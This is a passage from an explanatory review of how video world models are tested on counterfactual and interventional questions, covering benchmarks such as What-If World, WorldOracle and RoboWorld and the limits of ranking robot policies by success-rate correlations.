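Even for generated video, sharing the noise n across actions doesn't by itself keep the hidden disturbance the same, because the numbers in n have no fixed physical meaning. One number might determine whether a cyclist appears if the car accelerates, but the colour of a parked van if it brakes. Training on single outcomes doesn't prevent this, since the noise can be relabelled separately for each action, as *Counterfactual World Models* shows.

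Replacing a model's sampling method can also change its counterfactuals without changing the probability of anything it generates. For models that generate video as a series of discrete tokens, Ma and colleagues treat stored points on a line divided into segments as equivalent to stored Gumbel random numbers. Both give the same probabilities, but they can give different counterfactuals, as in Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes.

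Sharing the noise still helps find mistakes. Ma and colleagues use a simulator to mark the parts of each frame that the new action could have affected. With shared noise, any difference outside those parts comes from the model's error, not from random sampling. They plan to train models with a reward that penalises such differences and compares the affected parts with a simulated rerun. So far they have illustrated the idea only in a small grid world, which is deterministic and so has no hidden disturbance to match. The check also becomes useless when an action moves the camera, because almost every pixel then changes.

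### A game built to test what models learn about its rules

Video games can provide the missing ground truth, because a program can replay the same fight with one thing changed. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) built a turn-based fantasy combat game for this purpose. They object that developers often watch a few convincing videos and claim that a model has learned a game's rules, without defining what learning a rule would mean.

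Their definition uses statements about parallel versions of the same event. In the game, a warrior with a light weapon may carry a shield, but one with a heavy weapon can't. A warrior with a shield may block an attack, and a successful block prevents damage. To learn that a block prevents damage, a model has to represent how often the same fight would lead to damage without a block but not with one. The game can produce ordinary recordings, recordings with something set by hand, and pairs of clips that share a random seed and starting conditions. With enough pairs, the researchers can estimate these joint probabilities directly, which avoids the coupling problem that recordings of single outcomes can't resolve.

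As a first experiment, Ness and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pairs of still images showing the moment an attack lands. Their method works backwards from each image to the noise that would have produced it, and penalises the model if the two images in a pair lead to different noise. They compared the results with images from the game using SSIM, where higher scores mean closer structural matches.

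| Training | Difference between inferred noise in a pair | SSIM, reconstructed original | SSIM, counterfactual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.358 |
| Noise matching | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.129 |
| Noise matching plus a penalty for different early steps | 0.092 | 0.429 | 0.196 |

The training made the inferred noise agree much more closely, but the counterfactual images became less accurate. The noise may agree more because it no longer contains enough detail about the picture. Reconstructions of the original images also got worse, which fits this explanation. Ness and colleagues show examples in which the fine-tuned model adds a shield and leaves most of the scene unchanged, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. It used still images rather than a video world model, so for now the game is more useful as a test than the training method is as a solution.

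### Do video models follow unusual actions?

Most tests of large video models concern interventional queries. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a real image and two descriptions that differ in one physical detail. In one example, a van drives alongside the camera car, and the camera car either accelerates hard or brakes hard. The descriptions leave out the result, so the model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

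The benchmark has 319 such pairs from driving and robotics. Another AI model judges whether the two videos carry out their instructions, obey physics, keep the scene the same and differ in the right way. None of the nine video models tested scored above 52%, and the four open-source ones scored around 28%. The score was 40.4% for pairs that differed in force or degree, such as hard and gentle braking, and 14.2% for pairs that differed in surface friction. Cai and colleagues suggest models do better when a change has dramatic visible effects, whether or not the physics is simpler.

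Many of the videos looked convincing on their own. A model that produces nearly the same video for gentle and hard braking may pass a test that judges each video separately, but it can't help anyone choose how hard to brake. These models received written descriptions, though, so some failures may come from processing the text incorrectly. Models that receive a robot's exact commands need a different test.

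*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models against recordings of real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. It gives a model the first image and the recorded commands, then compares the model's video with what really happened. About 40% of the attempts in the main test recordings failed, which matters because models trained mostly on expert demonstrations tend to show attempts succeeding.

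The best model on one of the robots, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73.5 out of 100 for putting the robot and objects in the right places over recordings of about two minutes. For physical outcomes, such as whether the gripper was holding a cup, it scored 72.5 in the first 30 seconds but only 60.3 over the full recordings, where the other four models scored between 33 and 42. A model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about roughly 60% of them, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the benchmark's score combines several criteria for each attempt.

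One world model can predict movement much better than another without predicting outcomes any better. On recordings of a robot controlled by a learned policy, GE-Sim 2.0 was far better than another model, IRASim, at predicting the positions of the robot and objects (78.7 against 51.6). It was slightly worse on average at predicting what happened (57.0 against 62.2), though that difference is within the margin of error. Some of the errors in predicting outcomes may be unavoidable, because small unrecorded disturbances can decide whether a grasp succeeds, and even a perfect interventional model couldn't predict those disturbances.

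Further training can make a world model's predicted failures more realistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested a robot model on 240 action sequences from four policies and compared its predictions with results from a simulator. The original model often showed successful grasps where the simulator showed failures. After further training, which the paper calls counterfactual, the average error in predicted success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The test covers only what each action sequence would do, so it measures interventional rather than counterfactual accuracy.

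### Can a video model rank robot policies?

Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow, so researchers increasingly test policies inside video models. They usually compare success rates in the model with those from real trials. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the pairs of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a Spearman correlation of 1 means the policies rank in the same order in both.

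In the best cases, policy scores from video models correlate very strongly with results from real robots. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies controlled a simulated robot inside a video model, and an AI model judged the results. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. Evaluating all eight policies took 100 hours on one high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

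In RoboWorld, each policy chose its actions by looking at the generated video, so nothing outside the model influenced them. This directly tests how well the model answers interventional queries. The other study, like Duan and colleagues and *OSCAR* (2026), replayed in the model the actions that each policy had chosen on a real robot. Those actions depended on what happened in the real world. If the gripper misses, for example, the policy may reach for the object again, so its later actions are a clue that the first attempt failed. A model could use such clues to predict the outcome correctly without having learned what the actions do. This is the same problem as in the forest example, where hugging was evidence that the bear was a toy.

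High correlations can also hide large errors. Suppose three policies really succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and a video model gives them 60%, 70% and 80%. Both correlations are 1, but anyone relying on the model's success rates could deploy a robot that fails at least 70% of the time. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) examines whether a model preserves both the ranking of policies and the risks seen in real trials, although its main measure is still a correlation.

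A video model's ranking of robot policies can change with details that seem unrelated to physics. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks inside five video models. When the researchers cut the number of video-generation steps to two, the models whose image features had been trained only to reconstruct frames ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The models trained with an additional objective involving time kept the right order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a new policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors.

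### Why correct success rates don't settle single events

If a policy succeeds as often inside the video model as it does in reality, that is evidence that the model has the right average effects for the actions that policy takes. The model could still be wrong about individual trials. If the policy succeeds in 50 of 100 real trials and in 50 of the matching simulated ones, the model may have predicted every outcome correctly or every outcome wrongly. If the simulated successes are unrelated to the real ones, the model will be right about half the time.

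Checking each trial separately would reveal this, and WorldOracle does compare individual attempts. But a model that predicted every recorded attempt correctly would still have been tested only on the actions that the robot took. Even reproducing two policies' success rates exactly doesn't establish how likely one policy would have been to succeed in a trial where the other failed. That probability isn't needed to rank the policies, but it matters for explaining why a robot dropped a particular glass and whether a different policy would have held on to it.
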